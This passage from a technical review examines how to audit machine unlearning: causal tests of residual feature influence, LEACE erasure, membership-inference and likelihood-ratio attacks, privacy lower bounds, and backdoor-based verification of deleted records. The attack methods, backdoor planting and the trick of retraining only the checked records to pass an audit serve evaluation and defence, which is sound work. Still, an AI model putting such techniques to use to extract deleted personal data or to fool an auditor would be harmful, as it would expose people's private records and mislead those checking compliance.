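The first assumption is that the declared graph correctly shows the target's descendants and their causes. If the auditor leaves out the arrow from location to commute distance, the commute never changes and the loan model passes. Hidden common causes are just as dangerous and easier to overlook. Suppose A and B are 40 km apart and everyone lives 5 km from work. The data then show an average commute of 5 km at both places, so the mechanism estimated from them shows no effect of location. The averages match only because people chose their address to suit their workplace. Anyone who moved from A to B without changing jobs would commute well over 30 km.

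Adding the workplace to the graph as a cause of both location and commute distance is the correct repair, but the auditor then needs data on people who live at B and work near A, and this town has none. The mechanism will still return a number, but only by extrapolating. The lender's model may also be extrapolating when it scores such an applicant. An auditor should therefore check how many real people resemble the altered ones, and choose a contrast that has enough of them.

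The residual has to mean the same thing at both locations. The applicant's commute of 15 km is 3 km, or 25%, longer than predicted. If the percentage carries over rather than the distance, the commute from B is 40 km, not 35, and the total effect is 0.25. The data can help us choose between the two rules, because under the percentage rule commutes would vary more at B than at A.

Sometimes the data can't reveal the residual influence. Suppose A and B are 30 km apart on opposite sides of a town, with workplaces spread evenly between 10 and 20 km from A. Commutes from both places then range evenly from 10 to 20 km. The mechanism predicts 15 km for both, so CAFÉ assigns a 12 km commute from B to someone who commutes 12 km from A, and finds no influence. But that person's workplace is 18 km from B. Moving lengthens or shortens the commute by 5 km on average, so the loan model's true residual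 influence is 0.05.

*Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (2023) uses a similar example to show that two models with invertible noise, meaning that each observed value corresponds to exactly one value of the unobserved part, can produce identical data and still give different answers about the same individual. The paper proves that the answer is unique if the unobserved part is independent of the target's value and increasing it moves the descendant in the same direction whatever the target's value. In the town, a workplace farther from A lengthens the commute from A and shortens the one from B, which breaks the second condition. A map would show this, but no amount of data on where people live and how far they commute would.

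Finally, a result holds only for the contrast tested. For example, a move between two homes equally far from work would show no influence. Testing several pairs reduces the risk of missing an influence but requires more queries. The auditor should fix the pairs before seeing any results, because a provider who chooses them afterwards can pick one that passes.

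## Experiments in which the true residual influence is known

An auditor who tests a real lender's model can't check the result, because nobody knows how much location truly affects the scores. If two tests disagree about the same model, either could be wrong. The proof of concept had this problem with its data on income and drug use, and so did the first evaluation of CAFÉ, in 2025, with its three real datasets. On those, Mazhar and Galhotra judged CAFÉ by whether it picked out the features that other studies had found important, such as education, sex and age in the Adult census data. That is weak evidence, because a method can pick the right features and still measure their influence badly. The 2025 evaluation also used two semi-synthetic datasets, where the equations that generated the data gave the true ranking of the features. CAFÉ reproduced that ranking, but this doesn't show that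 it measured the size of each feature's influence correctly.

For the October 2026 revision, they built models whose true residual influence they could compute, and compared CAFÉ and the existing checks with it.

### Two networks with published probabilities

Both benchmarks are Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a causal graph in which each variable has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values. The Insurance network describes the risks of insuring car drivers, and ALARM describes monitored hospital patients. bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository* lists Insurance with 27 variables and 52 arrows, and ALARM with 37 variables and 46 arrows. Other researchers published Insurance in 1997 and ALARM in 1989 for other purposes, so Mazhar and Galhotra could not design the networks to suit CAFÉ, although they chose one target in each.

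Following CAFÉ's steps with the probabilities published in the tables gives the true residual influence. CAFÉ itself has to estimate these probabilities from a sample, as a real auditor would, and comparing its result with the true value shows how much accuracy it loses by doing so.

Whoever computes the true effect in these experiments has to choose how to link the same person's random draws under the two target values. As the car-ownership example showed, an average of absolute changes depends on this link, which can't be determined from the published tables. An audit that happens to use the same link will look more accurate than it would with real people.

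For each network, Mazhar and Galhotra used four unlearning methods to produce 60 candidate models, all of which still responded to the target. The simplest method retrains the model without the target's column. The second, from Yang and colleagues, shuffles the column and trains the model a little further.

The third, FOUL, comes from Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*. The developer changes the target's values in the training records and then moves the weights w once:

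w_new = w − η × (G_changed − G_original),

where G is the sum of the gradients over the original or the changed records, and η is the step size. The formula approximates what training on the changed records would have done, and it is reliable only when the change is small.

The fourth method, MIUL, comes from *Efficient Attribute Unlearning* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2022). It splits a neural network in two and adds a small extra network that estimates how much information about the target the first part passes to the second. Training then reduces this amount while preserving other information. MIUL was designed for images, for example to stop a face-recognition model from learning whether people wear glasses.

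Each network also had 15 clean controls, models whose inputs include neither the target nor any of its descendants. The target's true residual influence on them is therefore zero. Their inputs can still share a cause with the target, so they are a good test of whether a method wrongly counts association as influence.

### Detection and false alarms

CAFÉ detected all 60 candidates on both networks and raised no false alarms. The table compares it with three other methods, and the table's last column follows from how each method works.

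| Method | Failed models detected | Can it flag a clean control? |
|---|---|---|
| CAFÉ | All 60 on each network | No, if the graph is correct |
| Backdoor adjustment with the same graph | Fewer than half | Yes, by chance |
| KernelSHAP on 20 people | 45% on ALARM | Only through approximation error |
| Changing only the target's own input | None of those retrained without the column | No |

Checks based on association, such as the parity gap and the attribute inference attack, wrongly flag a clean control if its inputs happen to be associated with the target.

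CAFÉ's perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because they follow partly from how Mazhar and Galhotra built the models. They set the tolerance to zero, so any change in a prediction counted as a failure. A clean control can't fail this test, for the reason given in the previous section. A candidate uses something that changes with the target, so at least one of its predictions will almost certainly change. CAFÉ was therefore unlikely to get any of these models wrong, given the correct graph and working code.

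Mazhar and Galhotra also blended candidates with clean controls to make the influence progressively smaller. CAFÉ still detected an influence of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and estimated it to within 7%. That is useful for checking the software, but an influence that small would not matter to a regulator. A harder test of the verdict would set a tolerance of, say, 0.05 and use models with true influences of 0.04 and 0.06.

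The table shows that backdoor adjustment missed most of the failures even though it used the same causal graph as CAFÉ, so knowing the graph is not enough to detect them. Backdoor adjustment can miss a failure because of chance differences between people or because effects cancel out, and CAFÉ's paired comparison avoids both problems.

KernelSHAP's 45% is based on only 20 of the 240 people in the test, because it needs so many model calls per person that it could cover no more under the same limit as the other methods. Covering more people might have helped with models that still had the target's column, but not with those retrained without it.

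### How much survives retraining

Retraining without the target's column left 84% of the target's influence on one network and 93% on the other. Checks that change only the target's own input necessarily gave zero for these models, so an auditor who relied on those checks would have approved the models.

These percentages can be high because other inputs can carry the deleted column's influence. Suppose location affects default only through commute distance and fuel costs, and the lender's model receives both. Location then adds no predictive information, so a well-trained model barely uses it even when it is available. Deleting the column changes almost nothing, and nearly 100% of the influence remains. In the earlier calculation, where location also affected risk directly, two thirds remained.

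The percentage therefore depends on the target's position in the graph, and this experiment had only one target per network, so the results cannot be used to estimate how much influence usually survives. They do show that deleting a column and retraining is not generally enough, using networks that nobody built to make this point.

Shuffling did not remove the influence either. All 60 candidates, including the shuffled models, still responded to the target, although Yang and colleagues had reported SHAP values near zero for features unlearned this way.

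Rankings test CAFÉ's accuracy better than detection does. Mazhar and Galhotra compared features two at a time and counted how often each method identified the one with more influence on the model. Guessing would be right half the time. CAFÉ was right in 92% of the comparisons on Insurance and 93% on ALARM, while no existing check got above 71%. CAFÉ's average error in effect size was 0.011 on Insurance and 0.006 on ALARM. The way the controls were built doesn't guarantee these results, because CAFÉ had to estimate how far each feature's consequences reach.

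Developers have used parity gaps and SHAP values as evidence of successful feature unlearning, but the experiment shows that neither is a reliable substitute for a causal effect. The comparison arguably favors CAFÉ, since the "truth" is exactly the quantity that CAFÉ tries to estimate and a parity gap measures something else, so the result does not show that the parity gap is a bad measure in general.

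The models on both networks were small neural networks that predicted yes-or-no outcomes. CAFÉ's arithmetic is the same for a large model, but the experiment provides no evidence about how the four unlearning methods behave at that scale.

### The census audit

Mazhar and Galhotra tested neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees) that predict income from the Adult census data. By CAFÉ's measure, 94% of the influence of sex remained after retraining without the sex column, but direct-input checks detected none. Most of the remaining influence came through the relationship column. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists its values as wife, husband, own child, other relative, not in family and unmarried, and the first two indicate a person's sex almost directly.

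The relationship column is also a causal descendant of sex, not merely associated with it. If a woman recorded as "wife" had been a man in the same marriage, she would have been recorded as "husband".

For education, only 32% of the influence remained after retraining, whereas almost all of it remained for sex, even though the data and method were the same. Education affects people's occupations, for example, but an occupation presumably reveals much less about someone's education than "wife" reveals about their sex. A developer therefore can't assume that a result for one column will hold for another.

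Nobody knows the true effects in these data, so both percentages are ratios of two CAFÉ estimates. Those estimates also rely on a crude causal graph. Mazhar and Galhotra put the 11 variables in an order and drew an arrow from each one to every later one, which gives 55 arrows. They then deleted 10% or 20% of the arrows at random and repeated the audit, using 63 graphs in all. CAFÉ detected every failed model with every graph and reported exactly zero for two clean controls, but its estimates of the influence changed from graph to graph.

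Such a graph can't correct for causes missing from the data. Family wealth, for example, can affect both education and occupation, and CAFÉ would then count the whole association between the two as an effect of education. This matters less for sex, because hardly anything in a person's circumstances affects it. The finding that most of the influence of sex survives is therefore more convincing than the 32% for education, though both figures are approximate.

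### Chest X-rays

The hospital's true effect is also known in the chest X-ray study, because Mazhar and Galhotra could redraw the same chest in the style of either hospital's scanner. In the original model, changing the hospital moved the predicted probability by 0.2189 on average. Removing the hospital's name from the inputs cut this to 0.0370, or 17% of the original, so most of the influence had come through the name itself.

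The remaining influence came through the images. Data augmentation, which trains a model on altered copies of its images, reduced the influence to 0.0127, and LEACE, which edits the network's embeddings, reduced it to 0.0148. With a tolerance of 0.02, both of these models would pass, but the model from which only the hospital's name had been removed would fail. With a tolerance of 0.01, all three would fail.

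In the study's control version, the hospital and the scanner style depend only on a common cause. The parity gap and the probe gave misleading results on this version. The correct graph has no arrow from hospital to scanner, so CAFÉ leaves the image unchanged and finds no effect. If an auditor drew that arrow by mistake, CAFÉ would alter the image and count the model's response to the scanner as an effect of the hospital.

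### What LEACE removes

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced a formula that makes the average embedding the same for two groups while changing the embeddings as little as possible. For a yes-or-no target, it removes a single direction, whereas an older method often has to remove several dozen. Once the averages are equal, no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess, at least on the data used to fit the formula.

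A hospital's style can still have a causal effect on the model's score when the average embedding is the same for both styles. Suppose one number in the embedding is always 0 for images in hospital Y's style, and is −1 or 1 equally often for images in X's style, so both averages are 0. If the model adds 0.05 times this number to its score, redrawing an image from Y's style to X's raises the score by 0.05 for half the patients and lowers it by 0.05 for the other half. The average absolute change is 0.05, but LEACE removes nothing because the averages are already equal. An influence like the 0.0148 in the X-ray study can remain in this way.

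In the same example, anyone can identify the hospital by checking whether the number is 0. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found that this kind of information survives in real X-ray embeddings. They used LEACE to erase patients' sex, race and age together. With embeddings from a radiology model called RAD-DINO, a linear probe for sex correctly ranked 99.8% of pairs of one man and one woman before the erasure and 68.3% after it. A small neural network still ranked 99.4% correctly after the erasure.

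Even so, the edit changed a diagnostic classifier's predictions. Before erasure, the classifier using embeddings from another model, BiomedCLIP, mislabelled sick patients under 40 as healthy more often than sick patients in the largest age group. LEACE cut the gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. How well a probe can recover a target from the embeddings is therefore a poor guide to how much erasure has changed the predictions. Askari and Golnari also found that erasing these attributes did not make it harder to tell which patients had been in the training data.

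LEACE can also do damage when the information it erases is closely tied to what the model is supposed to predict. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied X-ray embeddings for detecting a collapsed lung. They tried to erase whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. About 88% of their images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

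A score that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for images without one. One way to make the averages equal is to subtract 0.77 from the score of every image with a tube. But among patients with a collapsed lung, those with a tube then score 0.23 and those without one score 1. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the edited score exactly who has a tube, and treated patients look healthier than untreated ones.

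He and colleagues observed a milder form of this. After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube performed exactly at chance on the data used to fit the edit. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still correctly rank 77.1% of pairs of patients with the same diagnosis, down from 87.0% before the edit. The edit also reduced the share of pairs that a linear detector for collapsed lungs ranked correctly, from 90.7% to 73.1%. When He and colleagues instead equalized the averages separately for each diagnosis, the leakage was about the same as with LEACE, but the detector still ranked 86.5% of pairs correctly.

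The linear probe's result is not evidence of success, because LEACE guarantees that result on those data. An auditor should test for information with new data and a nonlinear attacker, and test for influence with paired interventions.

### Planted failures

The two networks can show whether CAFÉ measures a target's overall influence correctly. Mazhar and Galhotra also planted failures that a population average would hide, to test whether CAFÉ can locate the influence.

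In one model, the target acted through two channels with effects of +0.53 and −0.50. These nearly cancelled, leaving a population figure of about 0.03, so the model would pass with a tolerance of 0.05. CAFÉ's channel probes found both effects. If a later update halved the second effect, the net effect would rise to 0.28, even though the model would depend less on the target.

In another model, the influence was concentrated in a tenth of the population. After retraining, the average over the whole population was 0.076, but CAFÉ reported 0.39 for the affected group, about five times as much. The other nine tenths must then have averaged about 0.04. A developer who saw only the 0.076 might spend time on what looks like a small problem for everyone, when the influence is large for a few people and slight for the rest.

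FOUL failed in the most surprising way. It reduced the population figure by 30% and also reduced the influence on the group with the large effect. But the influence on another group rose from 0.07 to 0.28, and it rose in every repetition of the experiment. Unlearning had moved some of the influence to people whom the target had barely affected before.

FOUL makes one change to weights that all groups share, so a correction for one group can easily disturb the predictions for another. An auditor who measures only the group that prompted the request will miss this side effect. Comparing the old and new models group by group would reveal it, if the data include a column that identifies the newly affected group.

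CAFÉ identified the responsible channel and group in the planted failures without wrongly flagging any others. When ranking channels on the two benchmark networks, including channels that share variables, it put 95% of pairs in the right order on Insurance and 87% on ALARM. Every other method did no better than guessing, which is unsurprising because most were not designed to separate channels. The more useful result is that CAFÉ's channel measurements remained fairly accurate even when the channels overlapped.

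### When the auditor gets something wrong

The results on the two networks assume a correct graph, but Mazhar and Galhotra also repeated the audits with deliberate errors in it. On each network, they added a false arrow from the target to an input that a clean control reads. CAFÉ then raised a false alarm for 93% of the clean controls on Insurance and 80% on ALARM. When they instead randomly added, deleted or reversed 20% of the arrows, the rates were 27% and 40%. The zero false alarms in the main experiment therefore depend heavily on the graph being correct.

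These mistakes are fairly easy to correct. In every case, the channel probes traced the false alarm to the input with the wrong arrow. An auditor can test that arrow by checking whether the target still helps to predict the input once the input's other direct causes are known. This test rejected every false arrow and only 3% of the true ones.

The test would be less reliable with real data, because the benchmarks contain no hidden common causes. Suppose the auditor wrongly draws an arrow from location to income when both depend on family wealth, which nobody recorded. Location then helps to predict income, so the test will support the wrong arrow. Mazhar and Galhotra also point out that the test cannot detect a reversed arrow and may reject a true one if the effect is weak.

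Leaving out an arrow is more dangerous, because it can make a failed model pass. When the arrow from the target to its most influential child was deleted, CAFÉ still detected every candidate, because some influence reached the models by other routes. A missing arrow hides the influence completely only if it cuts every declared route from the target to the model, as in the loan model, where commute distance is the only channel.

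That reassuring result also depends on the tolerance being zero. Suppose location adds 0.20 to the score through commute distance and 0.04 through fuel costs. An auditor who overlooks commute distance still measures 0.04, which counts as a detection if the tolerance is zero, but the model passes if the tolerance is 0.05.

Mazhar and Galhotra advise auditors to include an arrow when they are unsure, because extra arrows caused false alarms in their experiments but never hid a failure. The advice is sensible, but an extra arrow could still hide a failure. If the true effect through commute distance is +0.20 and a false arrow to income contributes −0.17, the total is 0.03, and the failed model passes with a tolerance of 0.05. Auditors should therefore check each channel even when the total is small.

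Errors in the mechanisms, the small regression models that predict each descendant, mostly affected the size of the measured influence. In a simulation with nonlinear relationships, linear mechanisms ranked the models correctly in 29 of 30 comparisons, but their average error was four to five times that of random forests, which was about 0.02. In the X-ray study, a 20% bias in the scanner mechanism produced an average error of about a third of the true effect of 0.0370, but the ranking was still correct 93% of the time. A crude mechanism is good enough for choosing the better of two unlearned models, but not for deciding whether either is just below a tolerance.

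The experiments also tested the advice that each person should keep their own residual. The table shows the share of pairs ranked correctly and the average error in the size of an effect.

| How the auditor fills in a descendant | Insurance | ALARM |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction plus the person's own residual | 91.9%, error 0.0105 | 93.2%, error 0.0058 |
| Prediction plus a random residual | 91.4%, error 0.0113 | 91.3%, error 0.0062 |
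| Prediction only | 86.1%, error 0.0233 | 87.5%, error 0.0153 |

Leaving out the residual more than doubled the error. Replacing it with a random one made little difference, but this may not hold for numeric inputs. All the variables in these networks are categories, and knowing someone's category reveals little about the unobserved circumstances behind it. Knowing that an applicant commutes exactly 15 km reveals much more, so replacing their residual with somebody else's would lose more information.

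No error in these tests made a failed model appear to pass. But Mazhar and Galhotra have not tested graphs drawn by somebody who wants the model to pass. Random deletions usually leave some route open, whereas a provider who knows which inputs the model relies on can leave out exactly the arrows that lead to them.

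## Tests for deleted training records

An auditor can test whether a model still depends on location by changing an applicant's location and querying the model again, but testing whether it still depends on a deleted training record requires changing the training set. The auditor trains one model with the record and then removes the record by unlearning, trains another model without the record, and compares the two. This comparison needs no causal graph because the auditor decides whether to include the record and keeps the rest of the data the same.

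Training involves chance, so even models retrained in the same way differ from each other. The auditor therefore needs many retrained and many unlearned models to test whether the unlearned ones differ from the retrained ones by more than the retrained ones differ among themselves.

### Guessing whether a model has seen a record

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a record was in its training data. It works because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, point out that the usual attack is unsuitable for testing unlearning because it distinguishes models that were trained on a record from models that weren't. An unlearning test has to distinguish models that were trained on the record and then unlearned it from models that were never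 trained on it. If unlearning worked perfectly, nobody could do this better than by random guessing.

The simplest attack, which Hayes and colleagues call a population attack, uses the same rule for every record. The auditor collects the unlearned model's answers on half of the forget set and on an equal number of unseen records, trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart, and tests it on the other half.

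The likelihood-ratio attack, which *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) introduced, uses a separate rule for each record. In the version for unlearning, the auditor

1. trains many models on random datasets that include the record, and unlearns it from each;
2. trains equally many models without the record;
3. takes the probability p that each model gives to the record's correct label, and turns it into a score φ = log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1;
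4. fits one normal distribution to the scores of the unlearned models and another to those of the retrained models;
5. computes the score of the model under audit and checks which distribution makes it likelier.

With means μ and standard deviations σ, and subscripts u for unlearned and r for retrained, the ratio is

Λ = N(φ; μ_u, σ_u²) / N(φ; μ_r, σ_r²).

Suppose a photograph scores 2 on average in unlearned models and 1 in retrained ones (probabilities of 88% and 73%), with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. If the audited model scores 1.8, Λ is about 28, so that score is about 28 times as likely if the model once trained on the photograph. If both fitted distributions are correct, no other test of this score detects more unlearned models at the same false-alarm rate.

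If unlearning went too far for another photograph, unlearned models might score 1 on it and retrained models 2. Across both photographs, unlearned and retrained models would then produce exactly the same mixture of scores. A population attack on these scores would be right half the time, and an auditor who relied on it would conclude that both photographs have been removed. An auditor with a separate threshold for each photograph would be right 95% of the time.

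Hayes and colleagues compared the population attack with the per-record attack. They trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and unlearned 40 different forget sets of 200 images from each classifier, which gave 10,240 unlearned models. Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After the two best unlearning methods, the population attack was right less than 55% of the time, but the per-record attack beat chance by two to three times as much. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the population attack, which takes less compute, may be good enough for choosing between two methods, though not for deciding whether either one works.

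Every method made some of the deleted images easier to detect than before. One reason is that records need different amounts of unlearning. When Hayes and colleagues unlearned random strings from a language model, the strings were hardest to detect after two passes over the data. By the tenth pass they were as easy to detect as at the start, because the model now assigned them implausibly low probabilities. Unlearning can also expose people who never asked for deletion. One method, which raises the error on the forget set while training further on the retain set, made the attack work better on nearly 70% of the retained images.

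### Partly removed records

A yes-or-no guess suits exact unlearning, where a record is either in or out. Approximate methods can remove a record partly, so *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each record a score between 0 and 1. As a simplified example, suppose the original model gives a photograph's correct label a probability of 98% and a model that never saw the photograph gives it 60%. An unlearned model that gives 79% is halfway between them and scores about 0.5. The actual method fits distributions between these two extremes. It can work with a single extra trained model, whereas the strongest attacks may need new models for every record tested.

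Wang and colleagues found traces of deleted records and damage to the model's behaviour on retained ones. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) also measured risk record by record and found that most approximate methods do not adequately protect both deleted and retained records.

### From guesses to a lower bound on ε

Attack accuracy does not directly test a certificate, which limits ε. Sarmasarkar and colleagues convert guesses into a lower bound on ε. Their audit has these steps:

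1. Divide the candidate records into m batches and choose half of the batches at random.
2. Train a model on the retain set plus the chosen batches, then unlearn the chosen batches. The other batches never enter training.
3. Using only the finished model, label r/2 batches "was in training" and r/2 batches "was not", and abstain on the rest. The labels come from likelihood ratios, calibrated on separate runs.
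4. Count the correct labels. This is the overlap score, and guessing at random gives r/2 on average.
5. Repeat with new random choices and average the scores.

Abstaining helps because wrong guesses about batches the auditor is unsure about lower the score. But an auditor who abstains too often makes too few guesses to support a high bound.

The conversion assumes δ = 0. Under a certificate with parameter ε, every unlearned model is within a factor e^ε of the same retrained reference, so two models that unlearned different batches are within a factor e^(2ε) of each other. Let M be the number of ways to choose half of the batches. Whatever the auditor concludes, the probability that one particular choice is the true one is then at most

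e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + M − 1).

With two batches, M is 2. An auditor who picks the right one 90% of the time shows that e^(2ε) is at least 9, so ε is at least 1.10. With six batches, M is 20, and an auditor who correctly names all three chosen batches 90% of the time shows that ε is at least 2.57. For partly correct guesses, Sarmasarkar and colleagues multiply the limit by the number of choices that would give the same overlap score. They report the largest ε that the results rule out with 95% confidence, so lucky guesses rarely lead to a false accusation.

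The experiments tested the audit on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and on a network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. For CIFAR-100, candidates were chosen either at random or mostly from classes that the retain set lacked. The table shows the lower bounds for three methods that had no valid certificate on these networks.

| Unlearning method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, separate classes | Shakespeare |
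|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set, then further training | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Hessian-based update | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

On CIFAR-100, the bounds for such methods often exceeded 50 to 60. The Hessian-based update comes with a proof, but the proof assumes a bowl-shaped training error, and the 142.5 figure shows that it gives little assurance for a network that breaks this assumption. Two methods whose certificates cover such networks had much smaller bounds. One of them, model clipping, limits the size of the weights and adds noise, and its bound was about zero.

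By the paper's formula, an auditor who labels 3,000 of 4,500 images, as on CIFAR-100, needs only about 66% correct labels to reach a bound of 80 on ε. The bound can be this large without full exposure of the deleted images because the certificate covers deletion of the whole forget set, so weak evidence from thousands of images adds up. The result still refutes any useful guarantee, since a certificate with ε = 1 would allow only about 52% correct labels.

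The bounds overstate the contrast between certified and uncertified methods because the audits used different settings. The CIFAR-100 audits of uncertified methods treated each image as its own batch, while the audits of certified methods used six batches of 750 images because the auditor could hardly beat chance on smaller ones. With six batches and the 100 runs used for model clipping, the formula can't give a bound above about 3.2, even if every guess is right. The bound for model clipping also stayed near zero when its certified ε was 100,000, which is practically no guarantee. Either the method removes far more than its proof guarantees, or the audit is too weak to detect what remains.

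On two simpler problems with convex loss functions, the audit's best lower bounds were 0.29 and 1.45 for methods certified at ε = 5. These results suggest that the audit's weakness partly explains the gap between its bounds and the certified values. The audit is also hard to extend to certificates with δ above zero, because with thousands of batches even a δ of 10⁻¹⁰ makes the bound useless.

The auditor must be able to rerun training. The audits of uncertified methods used 50 calibration runs and ten test runs. With six batches, the auditor calibrates each of the 20 possible choices separately, which takes 1,000 runs before the 100 test runs. This many runs is feasible for a small image classifier, but hardly for a large language model.

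### Planted records

A customer who contributes training data can prepare a test in advance. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020) describes an early scheme, Athena, that uses backdoors. The customer adds a small pattern to some of their images and gives those images a false label, so the model learns to associate the pattern with the label. After asking for deletion, the customer sends the model images with the pattern and counts how many still get the false label.

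Suppose a marked image gets the false label 90% of the time if the model still depends on the planted images, and 10% of the time otherwise. The customer sends ten marked images and concludes that deletion failed if at least six get the false label. If the answers are independent, the chance of a wrong conclusion is below 0.2% in either case. The test needs no retrained model and only a few queries, but only people who planted marked data before training can use it. Marked images are also unusually easy to detect, so their removal is weak evidence that an ordinary photograph from the same customer is gone. Every backdoor is also a security risk while it remains in the model.

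Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Really Unlearned?*, add that the customer checks the same records named in the deletion request. A provider can therefore pass without unlearning anything by briefly training the model to give those images their true labels. In the paper's alternative, IndirectVerify, the customer plants trigger samples and later asks for their deletion, but checks a different input, the reaction sample.

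To make the triggers affect the reaction sample, the customer alters them slightly until their gradients point in the same direction as the gradient that would give the reaction sample a chosen wrong label. A training step of size η on a trigger then changes the reaction sample's error, measured against that wrong label, by about

−η × (g_trigger · g_reaction).

If the trigger and the reaction sample both have gradient (3, 4), a training step lowers the error by 25η and moves the model towards the wrong label. If the trigger's gradient is (4, −3) instead, the step leaves the error unchanged. After enough steps that lower the error, the model mislabels the reaction sample. If the provider actually removes the triggers, the model should give the correct label again.

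This is indirect influence at the level of records, so checking only the triggers is like checking only the location column of the loan model. The design has weaknesses, though. A customer who sees only the model's answers would have to compute the gradients on a substitute model, and the effect may not carry over to the real one. Further training for unrelated reasons could also restore the correct label, because a small change to the model can change the label of an input close to the boundary between two labels.

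### Rare records in language models

Even a per-record attack can give a misleading result if the auditor tests the wrong records. Researchers usually choose the forget set at random, so it contains few unusual people. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this with emails from the energy company Enron. Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times in these emails, while Allentown's, 484, appears once.

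They compared three forget sets of the same size. One was a random sample. The "canary" set had the same emails, but with the area code in each phone number replaced by the rarest one, so any difference in leakage must come from the code. The "minority" set consisted of real emails with the rarest codes. They measured leakage as

(AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained,

where AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random email from the forget set above a random unseen one. Zero is ideal, a positive value means that traces remain, and a negative value means that the model has moved too far the other way. Comparing with the retrained model matters because rare emails may look different from the test emails even to a model that never saw either.

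The table shows the results for GPT-2, a small language model, with an attack based on the model's error.

| Unlearning method | Random | Canary | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.190 | 0.283 | 0.340 |
| Retraining only the last layers | 0.027 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.089 | 0.140 | 0.127 |
| SCRUB | 0.167 | 0.251 | 0.321 |

SCRUB trains the model to move away from its old answers on the forget set while keeping those on the retain set. Across six unlearning methods, three attacks, three datasets and two language models, leakage was in most cases at least 20% higher for the canary and minority sets than for the random set. When the unlearning method retrained the last layers, leakage was more than four times as high for the minority set as for the random set. If minority emails made up 1% of a forget set, the overall leakage would rise only from 0.027 to about 0.028,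 so the average would hide their higher leakage, much as it hid the small group of applicants in the loan example.

The row without unlearning shows that much of this gap existed before unlearning. Retraining the last layers removed 86% of the leakage for random emails but only 64% for minority emails, so this method worked less well for minority emails. Gradient ascent removed 53% and 63%, so it worked slightly better for them. Only the remaining leakage matters to someone whose phone number is in the data, but a developer needs to know whether to change the unlearning method or the original training.

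Some results for Llama-2, a larger model, showed the opposite pattern. Gradient ascent gave −0.562 for random emails and −0.464 for minority emails, so it went too far with both, and further with the random ones. Wei and colleagues recommend reporting the largest deviation from zero among the three sets, which would reveal either problem.

### Slightly altered copies

All the tests so far check the deleted record itself or an input chosen in advance. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, check slightly altered copies of it. An unlearned model and a retrained one may agree on a photograph, but after a change too small to see, only the unlearned model may still label it correctly. Hsu and colleagues call this residual knowledge and measure it as

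Pr[unlearned model labels the copy correctly] / Pr[retrained model labels the copy correctly],

where the copies are random and lie within a small distance of the original. If the unlearned model gets 90 of 100 noisy copies right and the retrained model gets 75, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 suggests that a trace of the photograph remains.

Hsu and colleagues deleted half of the images in one CIFAR-10 class by training the model further on the retain set with added noise. At a noise level of 0.013, with pixel values from 0 to 1, they found a ratio above 1 for 8.5% of the deleted images. For a different unlearning method on a smaller dataset, the share was 11% and rose to 48% at a noise level of 0.031.

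In the CIFAR-10 test, by contrast, the unlearned model mislabelled about 50% of the noisy copies and the retrained model only about 15%, so overall the unlearned model seemed to have forgotten too much. Anyone who looked only at the average would have missed a photograph that the unlearned model still recognized better than the retrained model did.

However, the experiment doesn't measure how much retrained models differ from one another. Hsu and colleagues set the retrained model's ratio to exactly 1 by comparing it with itself. A second model, retrained with different starting weights, would also do better than the first on some images and worse on others, although neither had seen them. Without knowing how often that happens, one can't attribute the whole 8.5% to traces of the deleted images. The ratio is also undefined when the retrained model gets every copy wrong, which is when correct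 answers from the unlearned model would be most suspicious. An auditor should therefore report both models' counts and compare them with the variation among several retrained models.

Despite these reservations, it makes sense to add noisy copies to membership inference. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) notes that the likelihood-ratio attack gets stronger when the attacker also queries altered versions of a record, such as shifted or mirrored images.

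### What follows from a failed attack

If an attack reliably beats chance against a proper control, the unlearned models differ from retrained ones. A failed attack doesn't put an upper limit on ε, because a better attack, different records or more runs might still find a difference.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also tried an older audit that compares two forget sets, and found that it was certain to fail with ten runs. Its bound would be zero even if every guess were right, because ten correct guesses are too few to rule out luck. Before reporting that an attack failed, an auditor should therefore check that it succeeds on the original model or on another model from which nothing has been deleted.

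That check is necessary but not sufficient, because unlearning can change the scores in a way that defeats a particular attack. Suppose a record's scores in retrained models follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, while its scores in unlearned models are 0 half the time and 4 the other half. The unlearned scores have the same mean and standard deviation, so the normal curves fitted to the two sets of scores are identical, and the likelihood-ratio attack does no better than chance. A plot of the scores would clearly show the difference. Hayes and colleagues found a real case in which the normal curve fitted poorly, and they warn against applying even the best current attack without checking its assumptions.

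A model that matches the retrained reference can still output the salary in a deleted email if other emails mention it too.

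## Erased facts in language models

The tests for deleted records check whether a model still depends on particular texts, but someone who wants a fact erased is worried about whether anyone can still extract it from the model. The fact may have appeared in many training documents, and the model may be able to infer it from related facts.

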